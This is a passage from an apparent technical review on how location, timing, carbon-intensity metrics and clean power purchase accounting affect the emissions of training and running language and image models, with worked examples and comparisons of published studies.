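Luccioni and Hernandez-Garcia looked at where researchers had run their experiments. For 500 papers published between 2012 and 2021, they emailed the first author to ask for the hardware, training time and location. They received enough information on 95 models from 77 papers. Of these, 51 handled language tasks (translation, question answering and finding names in text) and the rest handled images. For each model, they used the yearly average carbon intensity of its location, adjusted in some cases with figures from the company that ran the servers.

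Researchers trained 48 of the models in the United States, 18 in China and the rest in nine other countries, none of them in Africa or South America. The main source of electricity was coal for 38 models, gas for 23, oil for 12, hydroelectricity for 19 and nuclear power for 3. (The paper's text gives the number of low-carbon models as 34, but the figures in its table add up to 22.) The average carbon intensity was 372 g/kWh, below the paper's figure of 475 g/kWh for the world average.

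Some models trained with hydroelectricity emitted about 100 times less than models that used similar amounts of energy from coal or gas. The survey's average carbon intensity for coal is only five times that for hydroelectricity, but some hydroelectric grids are far cleaner than the hydroelectric average. In Canada, carbon intensity ranged from 1.3 to 52.9 g/kWh, depending on the province. Luccioni and Hernandez-Garcia calculated that the model that trained longest, for more than 400,000 processor-hours, would have emitted about 30 times less on the cleanest grid in the sample.

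The survey shows that where researchers run their experiments makes a large difference to emissions in practice, but it can't isolate the effect of location as a calculation for a single experiment can. Training the models used from about 10 kWh to more than 10,000 kWh, so training time also accounts for much of the spread in emissions. Only about 15% of the authors supplied details, and they may not be typical of the field.

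### Whether moving a job only displaces other work

Moving a job to a clean region lowers that job's footprint but may not lower total emissions as much. Lacoste and colleagues noted that if most researchers chose low-carbon locations, the servers there would fill up and other work would have to run elsewhere. The overall gain would then be much smaller than the 40-fold difference between the cleanest and dirtiest grids. Reviewers of Patterson and colleagues' 2021 paper argued that there was no gain, because every task in a green data centre pushes another into a dirtier one.

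Patterson and colleagues rejected this argument. They wrote that data centres are often partly idle because operators build them for peak demand, and that cloud companies buy spare land so that they can add buildings. Google trains its large models on dedicated TPU supercomputers, so training doesn't take machines away from ordinary computing. Training can also run far from users, which lets a company put its accelerators where the electricity is clean. Google was then installing many of its new TPUs in windy Oklahoma. They also argued that the supply of renewable energy can grow. There is already a surplus at some hours, and Google's long-term contracts normally pay for new wind and solar farms.

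This reply is more convincing for ordinary servers than for accelerators. Training jobs may not compete with web services, but they do compete with each other for TPUs and GPUs. If those chips are fully booked, a new job delays another or sends it to a different region. Spare land is useful to a company planning its next data centre, but it doesn't help a researcher who needs GPUs this week. Patterson and colleagues gave no measurements of idle accelerators or of where displaced jobs went, and most of them worked for Google, which sells cloud computing.

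Clean electricity can also run short when chips are plentiful. If a new job in Sweden uses power that Sweden would otherwise have sold to Poland, Polish power stations, which get more than half of their output from coal, have to replace it. The job's footprint looks small when calculated with Sweden's average carbon intensity, but the emissions it adds may be closer to those of running it in Poland. A university that buys ordinary grid power can't avoid this problem, but a company can avoid much of it by paying for a new wind farm to supply its data centre.

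Moving an experiment to a region with a cleaner grid reduces emissions most when that region has both idle accelerators and surplus low-carbon electricity. The reduction could be close to zero when both are scarce.

### What limits the choice of region

Changing region can be easy. After reading a draft of Patterson and colleagues' paper, some of their co-workers switched to a cleaner Google data centre to train a large language model. Researchers who use their own laboratory's servers can't switch in this way, and cloud customers face several constraints.

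Privacy rules can dictate where medical or financial data may go, as Lacoste and colleagues pointed out. Google Cloud's customer guide, *Use regions that consume low-carbon energy*, also recommends considering where the law requires data to be stored, how far away users are and how prices differ between regions. Distance matters mainly for services that have to answer quickly, so a pretraining run is easier to move to another continent than a chatbot.

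Moving a job to another region also means sending its data over a network. Wegmeth and colleagues warn that a researcher in Asia who uses a data centre in Norway should count the energy used by the transfer, though it is hard to measure. The transfer probably adds little for most training runs, because network equipment draws most of its power whether or not it is carrying data, as Patterson and colleagues noted in 2022.

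The cleaner region also needs suitable accelerators. If its grid emits half as much carbon per kilowatt-hour but the only GPUs available there use twice as much energy for the same job, moving the job there doesn't reduce its emissions.

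## How the hour and the season change emissions, and what shifting jobs saves

A researcher who can't change region can still change when a job runs. A grid's carbon intensity varies with the weather and with demand, so the same experiment can emit noticeably more at midnight than at dawn. The saving from waiting depends mostly on the grid and the length of the job, and it can disappear if the hardware sits idle in the meantime.

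### Why some grids vary more than others

Solar farms produce nothing at night and wind farms follow the weather. When their output falls or demand rises, gas and coal stations usually make up the difference, which raises carbon intensity. Britain gets much of its electricity from wind, and its carbon intensity varies widely. *COAST* (Feng, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) used half-hourly British figures for 2025 that ranged from 24 to 293 g/kWh, with a median of 124. California depends heavily on solar power, so its carbon intensity follows a regular daily curve (Hanafy, Sukprasert and colleagues, *Untangling the Carbon-Cost Tradeoffs and Stampede Effect Challenges in Cloud Computing*).

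Carbon intensity barely changes on grids that rely on one steady source. Quebec's hydroelectric grid is clean at all hours. According to *A Systematic Evaluation of the Potential of Carbon-Aware Execution for Scientific Workflows* (West, Moawad and colleagues, 2025), South Africa's grid is dirty at all hours because it runs mainly on coal. Delaying a job saves little carbon in either place. It saves the most where wind or solar shares the grid with coal or gas.

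West and colleagues estimated the emissions of two genetics analyses run at different times on the same eight machines in Germany. One emitted 261 g for each kilowatt-hour it used and the other 551 g. A yearly average for Germany would have given both the same figure. In *Synergies between AI Computing and Power Systems*, Pourahmadi, Corradi and Pinson (2025) therefore point out that yearly averages can help a user decide where to run a job, but only hourly or finer data can help decide when.

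Seasons matter less consistently. Dodge and colleagues' monthly figures varied little within each cloud region, probably because the same kinds of gas or coal stations supplied the additional electricity in most months. But the number of unusually clean hours can change with the season, even in marginal data. West and colleagues found that pausing jobs in California for up to 96 hours could cut emissions by more than 70% from February to June 2024 and in October. Clean periods were less common from July to September, possibly because people used more electricity and the grid had less surplus solar power.

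The season also affects a data centre's energy efficiency. In McDonald and colleagues' data centre, the rise in PUE from winter to summer changed a job's footprint more than the month did in any of the regions Dodge studied.

### The same run at different hours

Dodge and colleagues calculated the emissions of their six-hour BERT fine-tuning run for eight starting times on each of three days in Azure's Central US region. Starting at 6:00 gave the lowest emissions on all three days, between 2,204 and 2,257 g. Starting at midnight instead raised emissions by up to 8%. The largest difference in their results was 9%, between starts at 6:00 and 18:00 on the first day.

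These differences are small because a six-hour run averages out much of the variation, and because carbon intensity in Central US does not swing widely. The hour matters far more in West US, where carbon intensity often moves between very high and very low within a day.

### Flexible Start and Pause and Resume

Dodge and colleagues tested two ways of using this variation, both based on the five-minute records of the job's electricity use and the grid's carbon intensity.

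Flexible Start delays the job but never interrupts it. The algorithm checks start times at five-minute intervals over the next N hours. For each one, it multiplies the electricity used in every step by the carbon intensity at that moment and adds up the results, then picks the start time with the lowest total emissions.

Pause and Resume lets the job stop and restart. The algorithm takes a window as long as the job plus N hours, ranks its five-minute slots by carbon intensity, and runs the job only in the cleanest slots, using just enough of them to cover the job's length.

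Suppose a two-hour job draws 1 kW and may finish up to four hours late, and the hourly carbon intensity over those six hours is 500, 300, 450, 200, 400 and 250 g/kWh. Starting at once emits 800 g. Flexible Start begins in the fourth hour and emits 600 g. Pause and Resume runs in the fourth and sixth hours and emits 450 g. Pause and Resume never emits more than Flexible Start in such a calculation, because running without a break is one of the schedules it allows.

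The next table shows savings averaged over the 16 regions and 60 starting times spread through 2020. The image model is DenseNet 201, the largest of the three that trained in under half an hour.

| Run | Normal length | Flexible Start, 24 extra hours | Pause and Resume, 24 extra hours | Flexible Start, duration doubled | Pause and Resume, duration doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small image model | 25 minutes | 25.9% | 27.1% | 2.7% | 3.1% |
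| BERT fine-tuning | 6 hours | 14.5% | 19.0% | 7.0% | 9.5% |
| BERT pretraining | 36 hours | 3.4% | 8.5% | 4.1% | 11.0% |
| 6.1-billion-parameter model | 8 days | 0.5% | 2.5% | 2.6% | 11.4% |

When jobs have 24 extra hours to finish, short ones save the most. BERT fine-tuning needs 6 hours of a 30-hour window, so it can use the cleanest fifth of those hours. The 6.1-billion-parameter model needs 192 hours of a 216-hour window, so Pause and Resume can avoid only the dirtiest 11%. Flexible Start can save even less for this model, because an eight-day run passes through eight nights and eight afternoons whenever it begins.

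Allowing each job twice its running time reverses the ranking. The 25-minute job has a window of only 50 minutes, in which carbon intensity hardly changes. The large model's training run has a 16-day window and can avoid the dirtier half of it. Its saving of 11.4% is close to the 11.0% for BERT pretraining, which suggests that a window of about three days gives most of the benefit on these grids.

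Percentage savings don't account for the size of the jobs. A 2.5% saving on the large model's 13,812 kWh is equivalent to removing 345 kWh, over 100 times as much as BERT fine-tuning used in total. A laboratory with a few large runs and many small ones may therefore gain more from pausing the large runs, even if the percentage saved is much lower.

The savings also vary by region. Delaying the 25-minute job by up to 24 hours cut emissions by over 30% in several regions and by up to 80% in West US. For the eight-day run, the same delay cut emissions by less than 1.5% in every region.

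Two assumptions make these savings estimates optimistic. First, the algorithms scheduled jobs using data for a year that had already passed, including changes in carbon intensity that a real scheduler would have to forecast. WattTime's forecasts reached only 24 hours ahead, which is enough for short jobs but not for an eight-day one. Second, Dodge and colleagues assumed that stopping and restarting takes no time or energy. With the duration doubled, the large model would have paused about once every four hours, and each time 256 GPUs would have had to save their work and load it again. Waiting may save more now, though, because the data are from 2020 and many grids have since added wind and solar power, which probably makes their carbon intensity vary more.

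### What later studies found

Pause and Resume closely resembles a method that Wiesner, Behnke and colleagues proposed in *Let's Wait Awhile* (2021). That method runs a job in the cleanest slots before its deadline. Hanafy and colleagues applied it to jobs of different lengths in California, using average carbon intensity for 2020 to 2022. To cut emissions by 25%, a one-hour job needed 15 extra hours, a 12-hour job 25, a 24-hour job 45 and a 48-hour job 85. Raising the 12-hour job's saving from 25% to 30% took about twice as much extra waiting, and raising it to 35% took about four times as much.

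West and colleagues tested seven scientific data-processing jobs in seven regions. Allowing the jobs to pause could cut their emissions by over 20% in Britain in every month of 2024. In California, the savings were 40% to 65% with a window of only 6 to 12 hours. In South Africa, the savings were close to zero.

These savings are far larger than those Dodge and colleagues found, partly because West and colleagues used average instead of marginal carbon intensity. With marginal data, delaying whole jobs in California by up to 24 hours saved almost nothing. West and colleagues also assumed that every job was ready at 9:00 on a Monday, so their figures may not hold for jobs submitted at other times.

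The study by West and colleagues suggests that imperfect forecasts are a minor problem. Real forecasts of carbon intensity are wrong by 3% to 20%. When West and colleagues added a 15% error to the British data, the saving from delaying a job by up to 24 hours fell by 2 percentage points, from a best possible 34%. With a 96-hour window, it fell by 4.3 points from 43.5%. Wrong predictions of how long a job would run made almost no difference.

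The more important assumption in all of these calculations is that a machine is always free when the electricity is clean. In *OpenDC-STEAM*, Niewenhuis, Talluri and colleagues (2026) simulated whole data centres with a fixed number of machines. They replayed the job records of a Dutch research cluster, an Italian supercomputer and a Google cluster under the carbon intensities of 158 regions. Jobs ran when the carbon intensity was below the 35th percentile of the forecast for the coming week, and otherwise waited for up to 24 hours.

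Shifting jobs cut operational emissions by an average of 2.06% on the Dutch cluster, 2.85% on Google's and 0.74% on the Italian supercomputer, where over 90% of the jobs used GPUs. In the best case, the saving was about 7%. With shifting, jobs on the Dutch cluster waited 14 hours on average.

Niewenhuis and colleagues explain the difference with the example of a data centre that has three machines. Three jobs arrive when the electricity is dirty and two more a little later, and the scheduler delays all five until the same clean hour. Only three can start then, and one of the machines fails after that. Two jobs run on clean electricity, and the other three run later, when it is dirty again. A calculation that treats each job separately would count savings for all five.

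They contrast their results with *On the Limitations of Carbon-Aware Temporal and Spatial Workload Shifting* (2023), which reported savings of up to 40%. That figure is a maximum, so it should be compared with their best case of 7%, not their averages. It also comes from a model with perfect knowledge of the future, whereas the simulated data centres used a simple threshold, and a better rule might have saved more. Still, the gap is nearly sixfold, and two of its causes, idle machines and queues, exist in every real data centre.

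### Shifting queries

A chatbot can't delay its replies until the grid is cleaner. *Dissecting the Carbon-SLO Tension in Geo-Distributed LLM Serving* (2026) concludes that shifting work to another time doesn't suit interactive language models, so carbon-aware services send requests to data centres with cleaner electricity instead.

Other model queries, such as labelling a large set of documents overnight, have no user waiting. In *CATS*, Chen and Zong (2026) simulated 600,000 AI tasks of six kinds over one day, each with a time limit. Compared with a scheduler that always put speed first, delaying tasks cut emissions by 16.1%, and moving them to other regions cut emissions by 38.4%. The delays caused 3.27% of tasks to miss their time limits. The simulated machines were only 37% busy, so free GPUs were easy to find for delayed tasks. A service short of GPUs would have less room to delay tasks.

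### What waiting costs

An idle server can still draw up to half of its maximum power, according to Thamsen, Elkhatib and colleagues (2025) in *Energy-Aware Workflow Execution*. The air-cooled H100 server that Latif and colleagues measured drew 27% of its maximum when idle.

The saving from pausing a job depends on whether the server would have been on anyway. If it would, pausing adds no electricity use, but it shifts only the electricity used above the idle level to cleaner hours. The large model's saving of 11.4% would then shrink to about 8% if the idle draw were 27% of maximum power, and to about 6% if it were half.

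Pausing increases emissions if the researcher keeps the servers on only for this job. Doubling the duration would leave them idle for as many hours as they work, adding about 27% to the energy at the lower idle draw, more than twice the saving. With only 24 extra hours, the idle time would add about 3%, against a saving of 2.5%. Pausing a large training run therefore reduces emissions only if other jobs can use the GPUs during the breaks or the operator can switch them off.

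Storing a paused job's data matters much less. West and colleagues estimated that keeping a whole solid-state drive running through the pauses would take at most 0.28 kWh, with a 96-hour window, and noted that several jobs would normally share the drive.

Running many jobs only in clean hours also requires more machines, because the data centre must handle them all at once, and making that hardware causes embodied emissions. In the simulation of the Italian supercomputer, removing surplus machines cut total emissions by 15%, but by only 12.5% when jobs also shifted in time.

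Moving each job separately to the hours with the lowest emissions tends to crowd jobs into the same hours. Feng and colleagues simulated 157 days of jobs from a 2011 log of the Curie supercomputer, using British carbon intensity for 2025. When each job started at its lowest-emission time within the allowed window, emissions fell by 16.6%, but peak load rose by 8.5% and jobs waited 3.6 hours longer on average. Their own method, which adds a penalty for hours that other jobs have already taken, cut emissions by 15.4% with an average wait of 1.5 hours, and peak load was 20% lower than without shifting.

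These savings assume that every job starts exactly when the method recommends and that the carbon intensity is known in advance. Feng and colleagues also estimated each job's energy from its processor cores alone, so idle machines are counted as using no energy. The savings are much higher than those of Niewenhuis and colleagues partly for these reasons, and partly because the carbon intensity of Britain's grid varies so widely. The comparison between the two schedules is more reliable than either saving, since both rest on the same assumptions. Coordination removed the new peak and reduced the saving by only about one percentage point.

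Hanafy and colleagues note that data centres often pay a monthly charge, based on their highest power draw, that can make up 40% of the electricity bill. An operator therefore has a reason to discourage customers from all delaying their jobs to the same hour, even when that hour is the cleanest.

A job can avoid the delay by speeding up when electricity is clean and slowing or stopping when it isn't. Hanafy and colleagues calculated that a 24-hour training job for an image model in California could cut its emissions by up to 55% and still finish on time by using up to eight servers in clean hours. The extra computing time raised the cost by only 3% on average, because the model trained almost eight times as fast on eight servers. A physics simulation and a second image model gained less from extra servers, and the one that gained least saved at most 33% of its emissions and cost up to 36%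 more. A language model that already trains on hundreds of GPUs could use this method only if hundreds more were free when electricity was clean.

Batteries let a data centre store clean electricity and run its jobs without delay. In simulations by Niewenhuis and colleagues, they cut total emissions by 3% to 5% on average. In about a third of the regions they increased emissions, because the grid's carbon intensity varied too little for the savings to offset the emissions from manufacturing the batteries. Charging them quickly could also raise the data centre's peak power draw eightfold.

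Pourahmadi and colleagues warn that a data centre can lower its own footprint by shifting jobs without lowering the grid's total emissions, and that badly coordinated shifting could raise them. For example, if several large data centres move their work to the same sunny afternoon, their combined demand could exceed the surplus solar power, and a gas-fired power station would have to supply the rest.

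## Which carbon intensity figure is used: average, marginal or net of clean power purchases

Even with the same chip, region and hour, an experiment's calculated footprint depends on which kind of carbon intensity is used, and this choice can matter as much as the hardware. One training run in Google's Iowa data centre used about 30 kWh, which comes to 14.3 kg of CO2e, or 2.4 kg if the calculation credits Google's purchases of wind power.

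### Average intensity and imported electricity

Average carbon intensity is a grid's total emissions divided by its total electricity over a period, such as an hour or a year. Data providers usually calculate it for the electricity a zone uses, including imports. (A zone is a country, or a part of one with its own grid operator or market price.) Ferreira, Iglesias Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Impact of CI-Source Sensitivity in Carbon-Aware Resource Management Systems*, give the calculation:

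average intensity of a zone = sum over all supplying zones of (share of the electricity that comes from that zone × intensity of that zone's power stations)

Suppose a country generates 80% of the electricity it uses at 100 g/kWh and imports the rest from a neighbour whose stations emit 600 g/kWh. The electricity it uses then averages 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 600 = 200 g/kWh, twice the figure for its own stations.

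The shares are harder to find when the neighbour is also importing electricity. Providers use flow tracing, an algorithm that follows power back through every border it crossed. It assumes that all the electricity entering a zone mixes completely, so exports have the same mix as local consumption. Nobody can observe which station's power reaches a given socket, so the assumption is a convention, though a reasonable one.

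### Marginal intensity and a two-plant example

Marginal carbon intensity is the emissions caused by using one more kilowatt-hour. It depends on which power station raises its output when demand rises, and that station can be much dirtier or cleaner than the grid average.

A hypothetical grid has a wind farm, which emits nothing, and a coal station, which emits 900 g/kWh and can't run below 50 megawatts (MW, thousands of kilowatts). The wind farm can generate 40 MW all day.

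| | Afternoon | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | 100 MW | 60 MW |
| Coal output | 60 MW | 50 MW (its minimum) |
| Wind output | 40 MW | 10 MW (30 MW goes unused) |
| Average intensity | 540 g/kWh | 750 g/kWh |
| Marginal intensity | 900 g/kWh | 0 g/kWh |

Electricity is cleaner on average in the afternoon because wind supplies 40% of it. But the wind farm is already at its limit then, so the coal station supplies any additional demand. At night the coal station supplies most of the electricity, but the wind farm could meet additional demand without extra emissions because the operator is holding back 30 MW of its output. A one-hour, 100 kWh job has a smaller average footprint in the afternoon (54 kg against 75 kg at night) but a smaller marginal footprint at night (zero against 90 kg in the afternoon).

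Average intensity is useful for dividing the grid's emissions among its users so that every gram counts exactly once, while marginal intensity is useful for estimating how much the grid's emissions would change if the job ran. In the afternoon, the job adds 90 kg to the grid's total. Its footprint calculated with average intensity is 54 kg, and the other 36 kg is added to the footprints of everyone else on the grid. At night, the job adds nothing to the total, but its footprint calculated with average intensity is 75 kg, and the combined footprint of everyone else falls by the same amount.

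Marginal figures can't be used to divide total emissions among users. If every user in the afternoon hour multiplied their electricity by 900 g/kWh, they would together report 90 tonnes, though the coal station emitted 54. At night they would all report zero while the station emitted 45 tonnes.

### The case for marginal figures

Only the marginal figure estimates how a researcher's choice of when or where to run a job will change emissions. For this reason Dodge and colleagues, who built on the Software Carbon Intensity approach, proposed using marginal data specific to the place and time. WattTime, which supplied their data, and Microsoft have also promoted marginal figures.

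*One number per hour is not enough* (Shi and Yan, 2026) describes a simulation by Gorka, Rhodes and Roald that shifted data centre work around a test grid using several carbon signals. Only shifting by marginal intensity lowered the grid's emissions. Shifting by average intensity left them almost unchanged or slightly higher, and moved about 1% of the accounted emissions onto other users. This makes the large savings in the previous section less certain, since most of the largest rest on average figures.

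### The case against marginal figures

Wiesner and Kao (2025) argue in *Moving Beyond Marginal Carbon Intensity* that marginal intensity is unreliable for both accounting and scheduling, mainly because nobody can measure it. Market prices, congested power lines and the separate decisions of many operators determine which power station responds to a small change in demand. Providers therefore estimate marginal intensity with models trained on past prices and grid behaviour, and different models can give very different results. WattTime itself acknowledges that marginal emissions "are not directly measurable". Electricity Maps has stopped supplying marginal figures, although it thinks they may eventually be useful outside company accounts.

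Wiesner and Kao also object to how providers usually calculate marginal intensity, which is to find the power station that would respond to extra demand and use its emissions per kilowatt-hour. In their invented example of a day on a grid with solar, coal and gas power, the coal station is slow to change its output and generates more than the grid needs between 3:00 and 8:00. A job could run in those hours without causing any additional emissions, but the calculated figure is still high because it reflects a fossil-fuelled station. This objection applies more to the estimates than to the idea of marginal intensity, since one additional kilowatt-hour in those hours causes no emissions. Wiesner and Kao don't estimate how often such hours occur on real grids.

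Their objection about quantity is harder to answer. In the two-plant example, the marginal intensity at night is zero, but only for the first 30 MW. A job that drew 50 MW would use up the spare wind and take the other 20 MW from coal, so its average intensity would be 360 g/kWh. They propose that grid operators publish the amount of excess power instead. California publishes hourly figures for the power it holds back, and Britain, Australia and parts of continental Europe publish similar data, but many grids don't.

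Wiesner and Kao criticise average intensity as a guide to scheduling. They write that it hides how modern grids and electricity markets work, and they want a better marginal measure.

### Large data centres on the PJM grid

Shi and Yan tested how much the quantity problem matters on the grid run by PJM, the largest grid operator in the United States, whose territory includes the world's largest concentration of data centres, in Virginia. For every hour of 2025, they assigned output to the fossil-fuelled stations that were running (about 700 units in all) in order of cost. They then added a data centre that raised or lowered its demand by between 50 MW and 1,000 MW, and compared the resulting change in emissions with the change predicted from the marginal intensity.

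At 9:00 on 20 January 2025, the marginal figure was 960 g/kWh, the emissions rate of the coal unit next in line to supply more power. That unit could supply only 47.5 MW more. A 100 MW increase in demand took the remaining 52.5 MW from a gas unit that emitted 400 g/kWh, so the increase caused about 660 g/kWh, and the marginal figure was 45% too high. The marginal figure was exact for a 100 MW reduction in the same hour, because all of it would have come from the coal unit.

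| Increase in demand | Hours in which the marginal figure was wrong by more than 10% |
|---|---|
| 50 MW | 7–12% |
| 100 MW | 15–21% |
| 300 MW | 28–50% |
| 1,000 MW | 60–83% (July: 42%) |

The ranges cover the months of 2025. Errors were rarer in July because stations with emission rates between those of efficient gas and coal met more of the demand, so the rate changed less from one unit to the next.

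Few NLP experiments are large enough to make the marginal figure inaccurate. The eight-GPU fine-tuning run in the first section draws about 3 kW with cooling. A 100 MW increase would require roughly 80,000 GPUs to start at once, at the power Latif and colleagues measured for an H100 server in a stress test. On a congested grid, however, smaller changes can make the marginal figure inaccurate. Shi and Yan cite a model of German transmission lines in which it stayed exact only for changes of up to about 5 MW, or some 4,000 GPUs. Many small jobs that follow the same signal can also add up to a large change in demand.

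The errors largely cancel over time. The marginal intensities for load increases and reductions of the same size differed by more than 10% in a quarter to three quarters of hours, depending on the month and the size, but their monthly averages differed by at most 25 g/kWh. Marginal intensity is therefore more reliable for choosing a region than for choosing an hour. Cote and Sun, whom Shi and Yan cite, found a similar result when they added a 200 MW load at 1,000 random places and times in a model of the western US grid. Total emissions rose by 14% more than predicted from marginal figures.

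Average intensity was a much worse measure of the emissions the data centre caused. The average on PJM was about 350 g/kWh in January, while the stations that responded to a 100 MW increase emitted 650 g/kWh. Nuclear, wind and solar power bring the average down but don't respond to new demand. The 103.7 kWh fine-tuning run comes to 36 kg at the average rate and 67 kg at the marginal rate. Over the year, a data centre that declared its emissions at the grid average would have left other consumers to account for 47% to 59% of the emissions it caused.

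That share is probably too high, because the model leaves out transmission lines. It treats a coal unit as the marginal plant in 45% to 49% of hours, whereas coal-level rates made up 21% to 28% of the marginal figures PJM published for a site in Virginia. Weighting typical emission rates by PJM's January shares gives roughly 500 g/kWh instead of 650, which would reduce the January gap from 47% to about 30%. The gap would still be large, and its direction is hard to dispute on a grid where gas and coal plants do nearly all the adjusting to changes in demand.

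PJM's own signal, which it updates every five minutes, also changes too fast for scheduling long jobs. In January and July, consecutive readings fell in the same broad category (such as gas or coal) less than half the time. Shi and Yan conclude that a data centre should schedule work according to the emissions its change in demand will cause, and report that figure alongside its share of the grid average. They warn that a company that schedules by one measure and reports only the other can benefit from shifting emissions to its neighbours' accounts.

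### Two providers, two averages

Researchers who use average intensity still have to choose a data provider. Ferreira and colleagues compared hourly figures for 2024 from Electricity Maps and from Wattnet, a newer open-source service for Europe. Both trace electricity flows across borders and start from data published by European grid operators. They can differ in the emissions they assign to each type of power station, how they draw the zones, and how they handle storage and missing data.

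| Place | Electricity Maps (g/kWh) | Wattnet (g/kWh) | 103.7 kWh run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich | 279 | 300 | 29.0 or 31.1 kg |
| Milan | 173 | 169 | 17.9 or 17.5 kg |
| Graz | 80 | 105 | 8.3 or 10.9 kg |
| Bern | 17 | 23 | 1.8 or 2.4 kg |
| Lyon | 15 | 22 | 1.6 or 2.3 kg |

On the example day, 31 March 2024, the largest gap between Wattnet and Electricity Maps was 87.4 g/kWh in Munich, a third of the Electricity Maps figure for that hour. Relative to the yearly average, the two services differ most in zones with clean electricity. Wattnet's average for Lyon is 44% higher than that of Electricity Maps, and its figure was higher in almost every hour of the year, which suggests different assumptions about the power stations more than errors in the data. The two sets of figures rise and fall together (correlation 0.99), so a researcher who wants to know which hours are cleaner will get much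 the same answer from either service.

Ferreira and colleagues then gave each provider's data to a simulated scheduler that assigns image-recognition jobs to servers in the five cities. Switching provider changed the city that ranked as cleanest in 14.6% of decisions. The site that received the most work differed in 43.5% of comparisons.

The 43.5% is uncertain because the scheduler's choices are partly random. The complete assignment of jobs differed in 77% of comparisons between providers, but also in 78% of comparisons between reruns with the same provider. These comparisons covered complete assignments, not dominant sites, so they don't show how much of the 43.5% is due to chance. Some of it probably is, and Ferreira and colleagues don't attribute the changes to the choice of provider alone. The 14.6% is more certain because it comes directly from the data.

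A change in the ranking of cities often makes little difference to emissions. Lyon and Bern, for example, have such similar carbon intensities that either can rank first, and a job emits almost the same in both. The change in the reported total matters more. With Wattnet's data, the simulated jobs emitted 15% more per day while using 1% less energy. Two research groups that ran the same experiment in the same city could report a similar difference just because they took carbon intensity from different websites.

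### Counting clean power purchases

Companies can also calculate emissions from the electricity they have paid for. The most widely used rules come from GHG Protocol, a standards organisation, which calls emissions from purchased electricity Scope 2. Its 2015 guidance requires companies to report the results of two methods side by side (*Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary*, 2026). The location-based method uses the average intensity of the grids where the company operates. The market-based method uses the company's electricity contracts, including certificates. Each certificate represents a set amount of renewable generation, normally one megawatt-hour, and can be sold separately from the electricity itself.

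The well-known 57-fold saving in emissions that Patterson and colleagues reported depends on which carbon intensity figures are used. They compared the original Transformer on P100 GPUs in an average American data centre with the Evolved Transformer on TPUs in Iowa. For the GPUs they used the American grid average, but for Iowa they used the figure net of Google's wind power, which amounts to treating five-sixths of the data centre's electricity as carbon-free.

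| Training run | Energy | Carbon intensity | Emissions | Saving against the GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, P100s, average US data centre | 316 kWh | 429 g/kWh | 135.7 kg | |
| Evolved Transformer, TPUs in Iowa, purchases counted | 30 kWh | 80 g/kWh | 2.4 kg | 57-fold |
| Evolved Transformer, TPUs in Iowa, purchases left out | 30 kWh | 478 g/kWh | 14.3 kg | 9.5-fold |
| Transformer, TPUs in Iowa, purchases counted | 40 kWh | 80 g/kWh | 3.2 kg | 42-fold |
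| Transformer, TPUs in Iowa, purchases left out | 40 kWh | 478 g/kWh | 19.1 kg | 7-fold |

If the clean power purchases are not counted, moving to Iowa raises emissions, because its grid was 11% more carbon-intensive than the national average. The 9.5-fold saving then comes entirely from the chip, the building and the newer model. The last two rows compare the same experiment by keeping the model fixed, and the purchases still account for a factor of six.

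The 57-fold figure therefore compares a location-based footprint for the GPUs with a footprint net of clean power purchases for the TPUs. Other American data centre operators also bought clean power, and counting those purchases would have lowered the GPU footprint. However, Patterson and colleagues counted only purchases matched to the hours of use, which is a stricter test than most companies apply. Google still counts this way. *A smarter way to track and buy clean energy* (Stauffer, 2026) reports that the company tracks its clean power hour by hour with granular certificates, which record when the electricity was generated.

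Purchases can also lead to counting clean power twice. Suppose a company buys all 40 MW of the wind power in the two-plant example and declares zero emissions for it. The other users now share 60 MW of coal power and should calculate their emissions at 900 g/kWh, known as the residual mix because it describes the electricity that nobody has claimed. If they go on using the grid average of 540, all the users together declare 32 tonnes an hour, while the grid emits 54.

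### Whether purchases cut emissions

Buying a certificate changes a company's carbon accounts at once, but its effect on power station emissions depends on what would have happened without the purchase. If the wind farm in the example already exists and sells its certificates, the coal station burns as much coal as before. If the money pays for a further 10 MW of wind, coal output in the afternoon falls by 10 MW and emissions fall by 9 tonnes an hour. The new turbines don't reduce emissions at night, when the grid is already wasting wind.

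Critics of the current rules say too many purchases resemble the first case. GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Technical Working Group progress update* acknowledges that companies can report zero emissions using certificates that may not help decarbonise the grid. A briefing by the law firm Linklaters, *GHG Protocol consults on changes to Scope 2 emissions reporting*, gives the example of a German data centre that runs on gas power at night but counts certificates from Spanish solar farms, which generate by day. The critics would let companies claim only clean power generated in the same hour as they use it, on a grid that could deliver it to them. Some would also require the wind or solar farm to be new. GHG Protocol's *ISB Meeting 23 Minutes* (2026) call these three requirements the "Three Pillars" theory.

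Defenders of flexible rules answer that companies buy clean power voluntarily and will buy less of it if the rules become expensive to follow. They add that the market-based method was always a record of what a company bought, so it needs no physical link to the electricity the company used. Nine members of GHG Protocol's working group argued that hourly matching should be optional, in a paper on the website of EKOenergy, an environmental energy label. They cite research in which stricter matching had less effect on the climate.

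That can happen because the strict rules tie purchases to the buyer's own grid. A Swedish data centre that pays for a new Swedish wind farm displaces little coal, while the same money spent in Poland could displace a great deal. Some campaigners therefore want companies to report separately the emissions their purchases avoid, wherever that happens. Gavin McCormick, who runs WattTime, described this option to the news site Trellis as cheaper and having more impact (*What's next for the GHG Protocol's Scope 2 overhaul*).

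The case for counting a clean power purchase is strongest when the buyer signs a long-term contract before the wind or solar farm is built, since the developer can borrow against that contract. There is almost no case for counting certificates bought from an old hydroelectric dam. Readers can't tell from a net figure of 80 g/kWh which kind of purchase was counted, so they also need the location-based figure.

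### The revision of the Scope 2 rules

The GHG Protocol has been revising its 2015 guidance since 2022. Under its main proposal, hourly matching, a large company could claim clean power only for the hours in which that power was generated, and only if it could plausibly have reached where the company used it. Smaller organisations could keep matching their purchases to their use over the whole year, and existing long-term contracts would get special treatment.

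Hourly matching would matter a great deal for data centres because they run day and night. Suppose one uses 1 megawatt-hour every hour and buys the output of a solar farm that generates 24 megawatt-hours a day, all within eight hours of daylight. Purchases equal consumption over a day or a year, so the market-based footprint is zero. With hourly matching, the solar power covers only eight hours in 24. If the other 16 hours count at 500 g/kWh, the average footprint is 333 g/kWh.

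The proposal was open for consultation from October 2025 to January 2026 and received nearly 1,100 responses from 56 countries. Trellis reports that only 22% of respondents, and only 12% of responding businesses, strongly favoured hourly matching. Opponents mostly said that it would discourage clean energy purchases, that it would be hard to administer and audit, or that it should be optional. Charities and academics were evenly split. Since companies, industry groups and consultants sent 62% of the responses, the result reflects the rule's burden on its users more than whether it would work.

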